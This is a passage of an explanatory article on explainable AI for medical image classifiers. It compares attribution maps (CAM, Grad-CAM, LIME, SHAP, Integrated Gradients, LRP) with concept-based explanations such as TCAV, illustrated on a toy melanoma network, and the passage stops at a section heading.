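# Combining attribution maps and concept-based explanations for image classifiers, with medical imaging as the test case

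## How an image classifier decides, and the two questions an explanation can answer

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "melanoma" for a close-up photograph of a mole. Most classifiers in current medical research are deep neural networks, which compute their answers using millions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can tell why a network gave a particular answer just by looking at those numbers. Explainable AI is the field that tries to provide the reason.

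Two kinds of explanation dominate the discussion of image classifiers. An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, is a picture that shows how much each pixel or region contributed to one prediction. A concept-based explanation names the kind of visual feature that contributed, such as a colour, a texture, a body part or a clinical sign. A combined explanation gives both the location and the concept. Whether combining them is worthwhile depends on what each leaves out, which is easiest to see from how the network computes its score.

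### From pixels to a score

The standard design for images is the convolutional neural network. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of learned weights, often three by three. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch contains the pattern that the filter matches and low elsewhere. Sliding the filter across the whole image gives a grid of these sums, called a feature map or channel, which shows how strongly the filter responds at each position.

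A layer has many filters and so produces many channels. The next layer runs its own filters over those channels instead of over pixels. Early layers therefore respond to simple patterns like edges, and later layers to combinations such as textures and parts of objects. The network learns these patterns from labelled images; engineers do not choose them. During training, an algorithm adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the errors.

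*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a widely used network that takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The network halves the grid's width and height five times, ending with 2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid, or about 100,000 numbers. Each cell of the final grid corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, although the filters behind it draw on a wider area. The network then turns these numbers into one score per class.

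It does so in two steps. The first is global average pooling, an idea from *Network In Network* (2013), which replaces each feature map with its average, so the 2,048 grids become 2,048 numbers. *Network In Network* describes averaging as an advantage because it "sums out the spatial information", which makes the answer depend less on where an object is in the frame. But losing that information also makes the answer harder to explain.

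The second step weights the averages. Every class has one weight per channel, and the class score is the weighted sum:

logit = (weight 1 × average 1) + (weight 2 × average 2) + …

This raw score, before the network converts it into a probability, is called a logit. Softmax does the conversion by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, describe the same arrangement but set the bias, a constant usually added to the score, to zero because it hardly affects accuracy. They expect each channel to respond to some visual pattern, so its feature map shows where that pattern appears in the image.

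### A network small enough to work by hand

The arithmetic fits on a few lines if the network is tiny. Take a fictional melanoma classifier whose last layer has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, so that each channel holds four numbers, one for each quarter of the photograph. One channel responds to irregular pigment, a real warning sign of melanoma. The other responds to ink, of the kind a doctor might draw on the skin beside a suspicious mole. For one photograph the network produces these values:

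| Channel | Top-left | Top-right | Bottom-left | Bottom-right | Average | Melanoma weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pigment | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ink mark | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The melanoma logit is (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 4.

A classifier might learn to count ink towards melanoma if doctors had marked the moles that worried them, so that ink and melanoma often appeared together in the training photographs. Ink would then predict the label despite having no real link to the disease. Such a feature is a shortcut, also called a Clever Hans feature after a horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up cues from its trainer.

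The logit doesn't show where the evidence is in the image or what it consists of. If the lower ink mark moved from the bottom-right quarter to the bottom-left, both averages would stay the same and the logit would still be 4. A mole with twice as much irregular pigment and no ink would also score 4, and so would a harmless mole with no irregular pigment and twice as much ink. A doctor would want to treat the patients with those two moles very differently.

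Unlike the channels in the toy example, real channels have numbers but no names. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) give the name "fur" to channel 274 in one layer of VGG-16, another common network. They chose it after inspecting the image patches for which that channel mattered most to the prediction "dog". The name is their interpretation of these patches, and someone else might choose a different one. A concept can also be spread across several channels.

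### Where the evidence was, and what it was

The logit doesn't show which positions in the image raised the score or which visual features did. An explanation can try to recover either one. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) phrase the two questions as "Where does the model look?" and "What is the model thinking?" in *xAI-CV*, a survey of explainable AI for computer vision.

Answering one question can leave the other unanswered. Achtibat and colleagues show three portraits that a network classified into the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. The attribution maps highlight the eye region in all three, so the maps alone don't show how the features behind the predictions differ. In their analysis, these features differ a good deal: large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles and tear sacs for the oldest person.

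The same gap appears when a classifier makes a mistake. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) discusses a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 labels "shovel". A heatmap shows which regions influenced the label but doesn't explain the error. The paper's own method identifies two concepts, which it describes as "dirt" and "ski pants". Both are common in pictures of people shovelling, which suggests a testable hypothesis about why the model made the mistake.

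A network may have a good detector for ink and not use it on a particular photograph, so knowing what the network has learned isn't enough to explain a single decision. A local explanation is about one image, such as "ink raised the melanoma score for this patient." A global explanation is about a class or the whole model, such as "ink tends to raise the melanoma score." This distinction is separate from the one between "where" and "what", since a concept can have a score for a single image. People often confuse the two distinctions because attribution maps are local by construction and many concept methods began as global ones. Achtibat and colleagues use "glocal" for explanations that identify which of a model's general concepts mattered in one case.

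Explanations also differ in timing. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a trained model. A built-in explanation is part of how the model reaches its answer, as in a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from them alone. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of an explanation and its scope as independent, so a post hoc method is not necessarily local. In practice, most methods in pathology are both post hoc and local.

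Post hoc methods work on models that hospitals already have, but their explanations may not match the model's actual computation. Built-in methods reduce that risk but require a new model, often with extra labels for the concepts.

### Why medical imaging is the test case

Medicine is a good field for comparing these approaches because doctors can check both kinds of answer. A radiologist can outline a tumour, and the outline can be compared with a heatmap. Doctors also shared a vocabulary of visual signs long before classifiers existed. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* (Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara, 2026) describes how the grading scale for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, follows visible lesions. The mild stage has only microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), the moderate and severe stages also have haemorrhages and other lesions, and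 the most advanced stage has new vessel growth. There is no comparable list of the concepts a classifier should use to recognise a shovel.

Shortcuts are also a problem in medical imaging. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026), a guide for radiologists, cites classifiers that detected collapsed lungs by relying on the chest drains used to treat them. Such a model can score well in testing but miss the untreated patients it is meant to find.

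Hospitals can already buy the software. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counts 1,039 imaging tools among the more than 1,300 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised. In Europe, the AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output. Aktas and colleagues note that a July 2026 amendment postponed those duties to August 2028 for AI inside medical devices. The Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision does not cover such devices, so the law does not prescribe an explanation method.

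### What researchers use now

In practice, most explanations are post hoc. The best count comes from *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026), a scoping review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* of 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024. Of these, 305 (82.2%) used post hoc explanation and only 21 (5.7%) used intrinsically interpretable models. Among the post hoc studies, 163 produced visualisations such as heatmaps, 111 scored the relevance of input features, and six explained by example. The feature scores typically came from SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

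The review also sorts the same studies by the type of model. Deep learning accounts for 260 (70.1%) and classical machine learning for 67 (18.1%). Approaches based on concepts, prototypes or causal structure account for seven, or 1.9%. (A prototype network scores an image by how closely its patches resemble stored patches from training images.)

In these tables, "hybrid" means one thing for models and another for explanations. The 37 hybrid models (10%) mostly join a deep network to a classical algorithm or mix several model families. The 45 hybrid explanations (12.1%) add a post hoc method to a model that is already interpretable. Neither meaning refers to joining maps with concepts, which is roughly how Nguyen and colleagues use the word, so these counts don't show that such combinations are common. Another 13 studies fall under "combination", and those mostly pair SHAP with a heatmap.

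The 1.9% is probably slightly low because Fotopoulos classifies some concept bottleneck models as hybrid. But counting all 37 hybrids as concept-based, which most of them aren't, would only raise the share to 12%. The search covered PubMed and Scopus and may have missed work in computer science journals. It also left out pathology slides and dermoscopy, the magnified skin photography that the toy network imitates.

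Reviews of neighbouring fields suggest that those omissions make little difference. For skin lesions, *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* lists the common explanation methods, and all of them produce maps. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) covers 61 studies, some as recent as 2026. Of these, 36 used Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, and 49 gave only local explanations. None used a prototype network or TCAV, the best-known method for testing a model's sensitivity to a concept.

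Popularity is weak evidence of quality here, because only 193 of the 371 cancer-imaging studies (52%) reported any validation of their explanations. The most common kind, used in 104 studies, was feedback from experts or users, who typically judged whether an explanation looked reasonable. Ten studies used quantitative metrics, but most of those metrics measured the quality of the predictions, not the explanations.

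### The competing views

Researchers disagree about whether this situation should change and, if so, how. Much of the disagreement is about three things that experiments can measure. The first is faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computed, regardless of how plausible it looks. The others are whether explanations expose shortcuts and whether doctors make better decisions with them.

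The arguments for showing regions are largely practical. Heatmaps need no concept labels, work on existing models, and show where a finding is in the anatomy. Advocates of showing concepts reply that doctors reason in terms of findings. Aktas and colleagues argue that a diffuse heatmap is far less useful than being able to ask whether a model is using a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) to predict cancer.

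Achtibat and colleagues want to combine location and concepts after training. They say their method works on almost any network and places no extra demands on the data or the training. Critics object that any post hoc explanation, however detailed, may fail to reconstruct what the model did. People who take that objection seriously would build location and concepts into the classifier from the start. Researchers disagree about how much this reduces accuracy. Fotopoulos cites evidence that interpretable models consistently score 5% to 7% lower in AUC, a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, while Aktas and colleagues describe the supposed trade-off as increasingly contested.

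Another view is that rigorous validation matters more than explanation, so a tool that has performed well in clinical trials can be used without an account of each prediction. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology made performance and generalizability essential requirements for AI-based biomarkers, but only recommended explainability. Innani and colleagues themselves hold that explainability is not always strictly necessary but contributes strongly to trust, especially in early adoption and high-stakes decisions.

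## The case for showing where: attribution maps

Attribution maps are popular in medicine largely because they are easy to add: most methods need only a trained network and one image. Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, make this argument for brain scans: expert outlines of tumours are scarce and expensive, and a heatmap gives a rough location without them. (Their own networks are an awkward example, because they trained those on tumour outlines as well.)

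The other attraction is that a doctor can check a location at once. If a pneumonia classifier's heatmap highlights the corner of an X-ray, outside the lungs, a radiologist can suspect a problem without knowing how the network works. In *Attribution-Based Explainability in Medical Imaging*, a review of 101 studies, Alam, Bagheri Zadeh and Sheikh-Akbari (2025) prefer maps to other explanations because a map links the prediction to a place in the scan, so a clinician can see whether the model focused on the lesion or on an artefact.

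An experiment outside medicine shows how attribution maps can help expose and correct a biased classifier. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from that source but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. Heatmaps showed that it was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%.

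In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students also saw which image regions mattered to the predictions, three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

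In both experiments the map highlighted a region, and viewers identified the concept themselves. They could do so because the region contained one obvious thing, such as a face or a patch of snow. A large part of the argument over maps is about how often this is true of medical images.

### Adding up the feature maps: CAM and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping, or CAM, is the simplest method. The network averages its feature maps and then weights the averages, but Zhou and colleagues noticed that the order can be reversed: weight the feature maps first, add them together cell by cell, and leave the averaging until last. The total is the same, but the intermediate result is now a picture. For a class with weights *w*, the value at position (*x*, *y*) is

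M(x, y) = w₁ f₁(x, y) + w₂ f₂(x, y) + …

where fₖ(x, y) is the response of channel *k* at that position. Enlarging this grid to the size of the photograph gives the heatmap.

In the toy melanoma network, the top-left quarter has a pigment value of 4 (weight 2) and an ink value of 4 (weight 1), so it gets (2 × 4) + (1 × 4) = 12. The bottom-right quarter has only ink, also with a value of 4, so it gets 1 × 4 = 4. The other two quarters get 0. The network averages over four cells, so we divide each result by four to put it on the scale of the logit. This gives 3 at top-left and 1 at bottom-right, which add up to the logit of 4.

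CAM works only if the averaging step feeds straight into the class scores, as it does in ResNet-50. VGG-16 has further layers in between, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain the network before they could use CAM on it. Selvaraju and colleagues report that this raised the error rate from 30.4% to 33.4% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

Grad-CAM removes that restriction by getting its weights from gradients. A gradient measures how much the score would change if one number inside the network changed slightly, and software for training networks already computes gradients. The procedure has four steps:

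1. Run the image through the network and pick a class.
2. Compute the gradient of that class's logit with respect to every cell of every feature map in a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one.
3. Average the gradients within each channel, which gives one weight per channel.
4. Form the weighted sum of the feature maps and set negative values to zero.

In symbols, with *Z* cells per channel, *y* for the logit and Aᵏ for channel *k*:

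αₖ = (1/Z) × (sum over all cells of ∂y/∂Aᵏ)

map = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the toy network, raising one pigment cell by 1 raises the pigment average by 1/4 and the logit by 2/4, so pigment's weight is 0.5. Ink's weight is 0.25. The top-left cell gets (0.5 × 4) + (0.25 × 4) = 3, and the bottom-right cell gets 1. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM and CAM give the same map, up to a constant factor, on any network that suits CAM.

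Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but it makes approximations that don't show up in the toy network. If more layers follow the feature maps, the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and step 3 averages those differences away, so the map need not add up to the logit. Step 4 discards evidence against the class, so a feature that made melanoma less likely can vanish from the map. Selvaraju and colleagues kept this step partly because without it their error in locating objects rose from about 60% to 75%. This suggests that the step helps maps land on objects, but not necessarily that it helps them match the model.

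The maps are also coarse. Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 grid for VGG-16 and a 7 by 7 grid at the last layer of ResNet-50. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that the low resolution explains why their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles. A microaneurysm in a retinal photograph could be much smaller than one grid cell. Earlier layers have finer grids, but the researchers found that localisation got steadily worse the earlier the layer they used.

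### Hiding parts of the image: LIME and SHAP

Another way to test whether a region matters is to hide it and see how the score changes. This needs no access to the network's internals, so it works on any classifier, including a commercial product that returns only a prediction.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the huskies, begins by dividing the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies of the image with a random selection of patches greyed out and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from which patches were visible:

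g(z) = c + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch *i* is visible and 0 if it is hidden, *c* is a constant, and φᵢ is the patch's score in the explanation. LIME chooses the scores that minimise the squared difference between the formula's output and the classifier's. Each copy is weighted by exp(−D²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off, so copies that resemble the original count for more. LIME keeps only a few patches so that the explanation is readable, ten in the researchers' image examples.

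We can show this on the toy network by hiding cells of the final grid instead of patches of pixels. To hide a cell, we set both of its channels to zero. LIME normally explains a probability, but we use the logit to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Cells hidden | Melanoma logit |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Top-left | 1 |
| Bottom-right | 3 |
| Both | 0 |

A formula with weights of 3 for the top-left cell, 1 for the bottom-right cell and 0 for the empty cells fits every row exactly, so LIME gives the same map as CAM. The maps match because this network is linear in its feature maps, so each cell adds a fixed amount whatever the others contain. Real classifiers are not linear in their pixels, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the image in question.

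They also point out that the presence or absence of patches can't explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", since the cue is everywhere in the image. A medical classifier that responded to the overall brightness of a scan would pose the same problem. LIME was also slow, taking around ten minutes per image for Google's Inception network in 2016. Its results depend on random samples and on settings such as σ, which is one reason to take seriously the argument in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) that LIME explanations are themselves uncertain.

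SHAP addresses a weakness in hiding one region at a time. If a classifier outputs 1 when it finds disease in both lungs and 0 otherwise, hiding either diseased lung lowers the score from 1 to 0. Each lung then gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to 2, twice the actual score. SHAP instead uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. This method reveals the regions one by one, records how much each adds to the score, and averages over every possible order. A lung adds 0 if it appears first and 1 if it appears second, so each gets 1/2.

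For *d* regions, the formula is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without region i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the score when only the regions in *S* are visible and |S| is the number of regions in *S*. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in *S* come before region *i*. In the toy network the order makes no difference. Top-left takes the logit from 0 to 3 if it appears before bottom-right and from 1 to 4 if it appears after. Its value is 3, and the value for bottom-right is 1.

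*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and gave the main theoretical argument for it. The paper sets three requirements for explanations that take the form of LIME's formula: the scores must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. Only the Shapley value meets all three, and LIME with its usual settings violates at least one.

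Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, because the number of possible sets doubles with every region. Twenty regions give about a million versions of the image. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP reduces the computation by sampling some of the versions and fitting LIME's formula with different weights. Versions with nearly everything or nearly nothing hidden get the most weight. With four regions, a version showing one or three of them gets twice the weight of a version showing two. Fitting the formula to every version with these weights gives the exact Shapley values.

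### Accumulating gradients: Integrated Gradients

Computing gradients is much faster than hiding regions, but gradients can miss a feature that matters. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a score that rises with an input *x* until *x* reaches 1, then stays at 1. If *x* is 2, the gradient is zero because a small change in *x* doesn't affect the score, even though the score would be 0 if *x* were 0. Researchers call this saturation, and it may well occur when a classifier's confidence is already very high.

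Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients over the whole journey from an uninformative image, called the baseline, to the real one. With a black baseline, the picture gradually brightens from black to full strength. At each step the method computes the gradient of the score for every pixel. It then averages these gradients and multiplies by how far the pixel travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

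Here *x* is the image, *b* is the baseline, *F* is the classifier's score and α runs from 0 (baseline) to 1 (image). The pixel attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), the difference between the two images' scores. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the attribution total within 5% of F(x) − F(b), and they recommend checking this every time.

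For the toy network's feature maps, with a grid of zeros as the baseline, the gradients are constant at 0.5 for pigment and 0.25 for ink. The result is again 3 and 1.

Integrated Gradients can show much finer detail than Grad-CAM because it works on pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy. In their example retinal photograph, the attribution falls on a few small spots that seem to be lesions, with positive values around the edges and negative values inside. They conclude that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. A blurry patch over the same area could not support such a specific finding, although the finding comes from only one image.

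### Sharing out the score backwards: layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the score as a fixed quantity to hand back through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the class score at the output. Each unit passes its share, called relevance, to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

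relevance passed from unit k to unit i = Rₖ × (aᵢwᵢₖ) / (sum of aₕwₕₖ over all inputs h)

Here Rₖ is the relevance of unit *k*, aᵢ is the output of unit *i*, and wᵢₖ is the weight connecting them. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels.

In the toy network, the pigment average and the ink average each contribute 2 to the logit of 4, so each receives a relevance of 2. All the pigment is in the top-left quarter, which gets the full 2. The ink is split evenly between the top-left and bottom-right quarters, so each gets 1 from the ink. Adding the channels together gives 3 at top-left and 1 at bottom-right.

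LRP needs a single backward pass and works on an already trained network if its weights and layers are accessible. It also keeps negative evidence. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes LRP maps for tissue-slide classifiers, where red marks evidence for a class and blue marks evidence against it.

But the basic formula breaks down when the contributions in the denominator cancel out, so users modify it. One variant, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the denominator. Others treat positive and negative contributions differently, and users often apply different rules in different layers. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, not as one algorithm, and say that methods with different results can satisfy them.

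Sundararajan and colleagues have a more basic objection. They construct two networks that give the same output for every possible input, yet LRP produces different attributions for them. They consider this a flaw because training could have arrived at either network by accident. A defender of LRP might reply that an explanation of how a network computed its answer should depend on the computation. The objection should persuade someone who wants to know how the output depends on the pixels, but it has less force for someone who wants to inspect the network's internal steps.

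### How the choice of baseline or region changes the answer

All these methods give 3 and 1 for the toy network, but only because it is linear and because "absent" has meant zero throughout. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A value of 1 would mean that they ranked the features identically.)

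The baseline matters even for a linear model. Suppose the clinic inks a reference mark in the bottom-right corner of every photograph. That corner adds 1 to the melanoma logit relative to a blank image, but nothing relative to a typical photograph from the clinic, which has the same mark. With the typical photograph as the baseline, top-left still gets 3, and the total is now 3 because that photograph already scores 1. Both maps are correct, but a developer looking for shortcuts would want the comparison with a blank image, since the other one hides the mark's effect.

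With a non-linear model, changing the baseline can also move credit from one feature to another. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. A comparable classifier would flag a mole only if it is both dark and asymmetric. Integrated Gradients gives each input 1/2 if the baseline has neither property, but gives all the credit to asymmetry if the baseline is already dark.

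Black is the usual baseline for Integrated Gradients, but it is questionable for images of skin. The formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, however much the classifier relies on it. The darkest parts of a mole could therefore look unimportant. Alternatives, which each define absence differently, include a blurred copy of the image, the average training image, and an average over many baselines drawn from the training set.

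Attribution methods can disagree even when they share a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two inputs. The inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline for both is zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, because that input determines the score at every point on the path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit, because neither raises the score without the other. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

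For LIME and SHAP, the boundaries of the regions matter as well. Dividing the toy photograph into left and right halves gives the left half a score of 3, so the map highlights the bottom-left quarter even though it contributed nothing. The fill used for hidden regions is just as important. A grey square on pale skin is itself a visible object, and the training data may have contained nothing like it.

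Researchers disagree about how to fill in a hidden region. One option is to replace it without regard to the rest of the image, which tests how the model responds to an intervention but may create impossible pictures. The other is to fill it with whatever is likely given the visible parts, which keeps the picture realistic but can give a region credit merely because it is correlated with something the model uses. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, but their practical methods typically assume that features are independent, which neighbouring parts of a photograph aren't.

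Attribution maps can still be useful, but a heatmap means little unless its caption states what the image was compared with. Researchers test separately whether a map matches the model, for example by randomising the network's weights.

### What the map leaves out

Suppose the map is exactly right. For the toy photograph, it assigns 3 of the 4 points, or 75% of the evidence, to the top-left quarter. That quarter contains both irregular pigment and ink, and the map doesn't show how much each contributed.

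Other photographs would produce an identical map. If the top-left quarter had a pigment value of 6 and no ink, CAM would give it 2 × 6 = 12. CAM would also give it 12 if it had an ink value of 12 and no irregular pigment, and the entire melanoma score would then come from ink. A doctor might notice the highlighted ink at bottom-right, where it is on its own. But the highlighted area at top-left is the mole, which a good classifier should use, so the doctor has no reason to object.

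A finer grid would help only if the two features occupied different pixels, and often they don't. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a golf ball, which a network might recognise by its round shape or by its dimples, both properties of the same region. Achtibat and colleagues found that maps for a bird classifier almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species. They describe an attribution map as many internal processes superimposed on one another. In the LRP calculation above, there were separate totals of 2 for pigment and 2 for ink halfway back through the network, but the last step lost this distinction by adding them together.

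Maps are also hard to combine across images, because the same position can contain different things in each one. If a second patient's photograph has the mole at bottom-right and the stray ink at top-left, the map reads 1 and 3 instead of 3 and 1. The average of the two maps is 2 and 2, which describes neither patient and doesn't show how much the mole or the ink mattered. De Santis and colleagues conclude that maps can explain only one image at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to summarise a model by picking representative examples. For text they could count how often a word mattered, but they had no equivalent way to match patches across photographs, and they left the problem for later work.

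Some medical images are a partial exception, since scans of the same organ can be lined up. Nguezet and colleagues turn heatmaps of brain scans into tumour outlines and lay them over a standard atlas to identify the brain structure at each position. Positions can then be compared across patients if the alignment is good. However, these anatomical names would show only that a classifier relied on, say, the temporal lobe in many patients, not whether it responded to a tumour's bright rim, irregular border or surrounding swelling.

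## The case for showing what: concept vectors and TCAV

The main argument for concept-based explanations is that they use the same terms as doctors, who describe disease by findings such as an irregular border or enlarged cell nuclei. In *Concept attribution*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) argue that a physician looking at a tissue slide might wonder whether the diagnosis would change if the nuclei were larger or their texture less regular, and that changing individual pixels doesn't answer that.

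Some findings don't have a location of their own. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) note that heatmaps suit objects like cars, whose tyres and headlights are in different places. The structures in a skin lesion often overlap and spread across the image. Asymmetry is a property of the whole mole, so if a classifier relied on it, a heatmap might just highlight the mole.

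Heatmaps are hard to combine across images, but a concept means the same thing in every image. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) therefore summarises a concept's effect on a whole class in a single number. A hospital that suspects that its melanoma classifier relies on ink would probably prefer that number to a separate heatmap for each image.

### How TCAV works

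Kim and colleagues' method is called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. It treats the numbers in one layer of the network as coordinates, so that each image is a point in a space with many dimensions. If the network has learned to recognise stripes, striped images should lie further along some direction in that space than other images do. That direction is the concept vector. The procedure has six steps:

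1. Collect images that show the concept, and a second set of random images. Neither set has to come from the classifier's training data.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations with a flat boundary.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the concept images. This is the concept activation vector, or CAV.
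5. For each image of the class under study, compute how the class logit would change if the activations moved slightly along the vector.
6. Report the share of those images for which the change is positive.

Step 5 is a directional derivative. If f(x) stands for the activations of image *x*, *h* for the rest of the network up to the class logit, and *v* for the concept vector, then

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

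TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

The dot product multiplies the gradient and the concept vector entry by entry and adds up the products. A score near 1 means more of the concept would raise the logit for almost every image in the class, and a score near 0 means it would lower the logit for almost every image. A score around 0.5 indicates no consistent effect.

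There is a simpler way to get the vector, which replaces steps 3 and 4 with a subtraction:

v = (mean activations of the concept images) − (mean activations of the random images)

De Santis and colleagues use this difference-of-means vector, as does *ConEx* (2026), a method for making concept-based heatmaps. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) cite a measurement that computing it is about 46 times faster than fitting a classifier. In their own experiments, it was at least as stable as the classifier's vector for the same computing time.

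### TCAV on the toy network

The toy melanoma network averages each of its two channels, so each photograph becomes a point whose coordinates are average pigment and average ink. Suppose the photographs of irregular pigment have mean activations of (4, 1) and the random photographs have (1, 1). The difference is (3, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. If the photographs of ink have a mean of (1, 3), the same calculation gives the vector (0, 1).

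The logit is 2 × pigment + 1 × ink, so its gradient is (2, 1) for every photograph. The derivative along the pigment vector is (2 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 2, and along the ink vector it is (2 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1. Both derivatives are positive for every melanoma photograph, so pigment and ink each get a TCAV score of 1.0.

This result shows that ink raises the melanoma score, which the heatmap couldn't do. But it doesn't show that pigment has twice the effect, because TCAV counts the signs of effects and ignores their sizes. De Santis and colleagues make the same criticism using the example of golf balls, where "grass" and "dimples" could have identical scores even if one contributed far more to the prediction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the score uses only the sign and say that another measure could include the size.

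TCAV measures how sensitive the model is to a concept, not how much the concept contributed to actual predictions. The derivative describes how the model's output would change if a photograph had slightly more ink, so ink could score 1.0 even if none of the melanoma photographs contained any.

The score also does not show where in the image a concept appears. Moving an ink mark to another corner does not change the calculation. De Santis and colleagues point out that without a location, it is hard to check whether a high score reflects the intended concept or a related one.

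### Ruling out chance

Any two sets of images will produce a vector, even two random sets, so a vector may mean nothing. The last grid of ResNet-50 has about 100,000 numbers per image, and with only a few dozen images in so many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two sets.

A meaningless vector can get a perfect score. In the toy network, the derivative along a vector (a, b) is positive whenever 2a + b is greater than zero, which is true of half of all directions. A random vector would score 1.0 about half the time and 0 otherwise.

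Kim and colleagues deal with this by repeating the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times. A meaningful concept should score similarly on each run, while scores for a meaningless one should scatter around 0.5. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to correct for testing multiple hypotheses. In one layer of a network for everyday photographs, the "dotted" concept scored high for zebras but failed this test. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" was always the most important for zebras.

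Repeated runs matter even for real concepts. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user might get a score of 0.7 on one run and 0.5 on the next. Using more random images makes the vector steadier, but the score may keep fluctuating, because derivatives close to zero can switch sign after a tiny change in the vector. They recommend averaging several runs with modest sets of random images rather than doing one large run. *α-TCAV* (2026) traces the same problem to counting each image as exactly 0 or 1, which it calls overconfident.

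Passing the test shows that an effect is repeatable, but the vector could still represent something that often appears alongside the intended concept.

### Checking TCAV against a known answer

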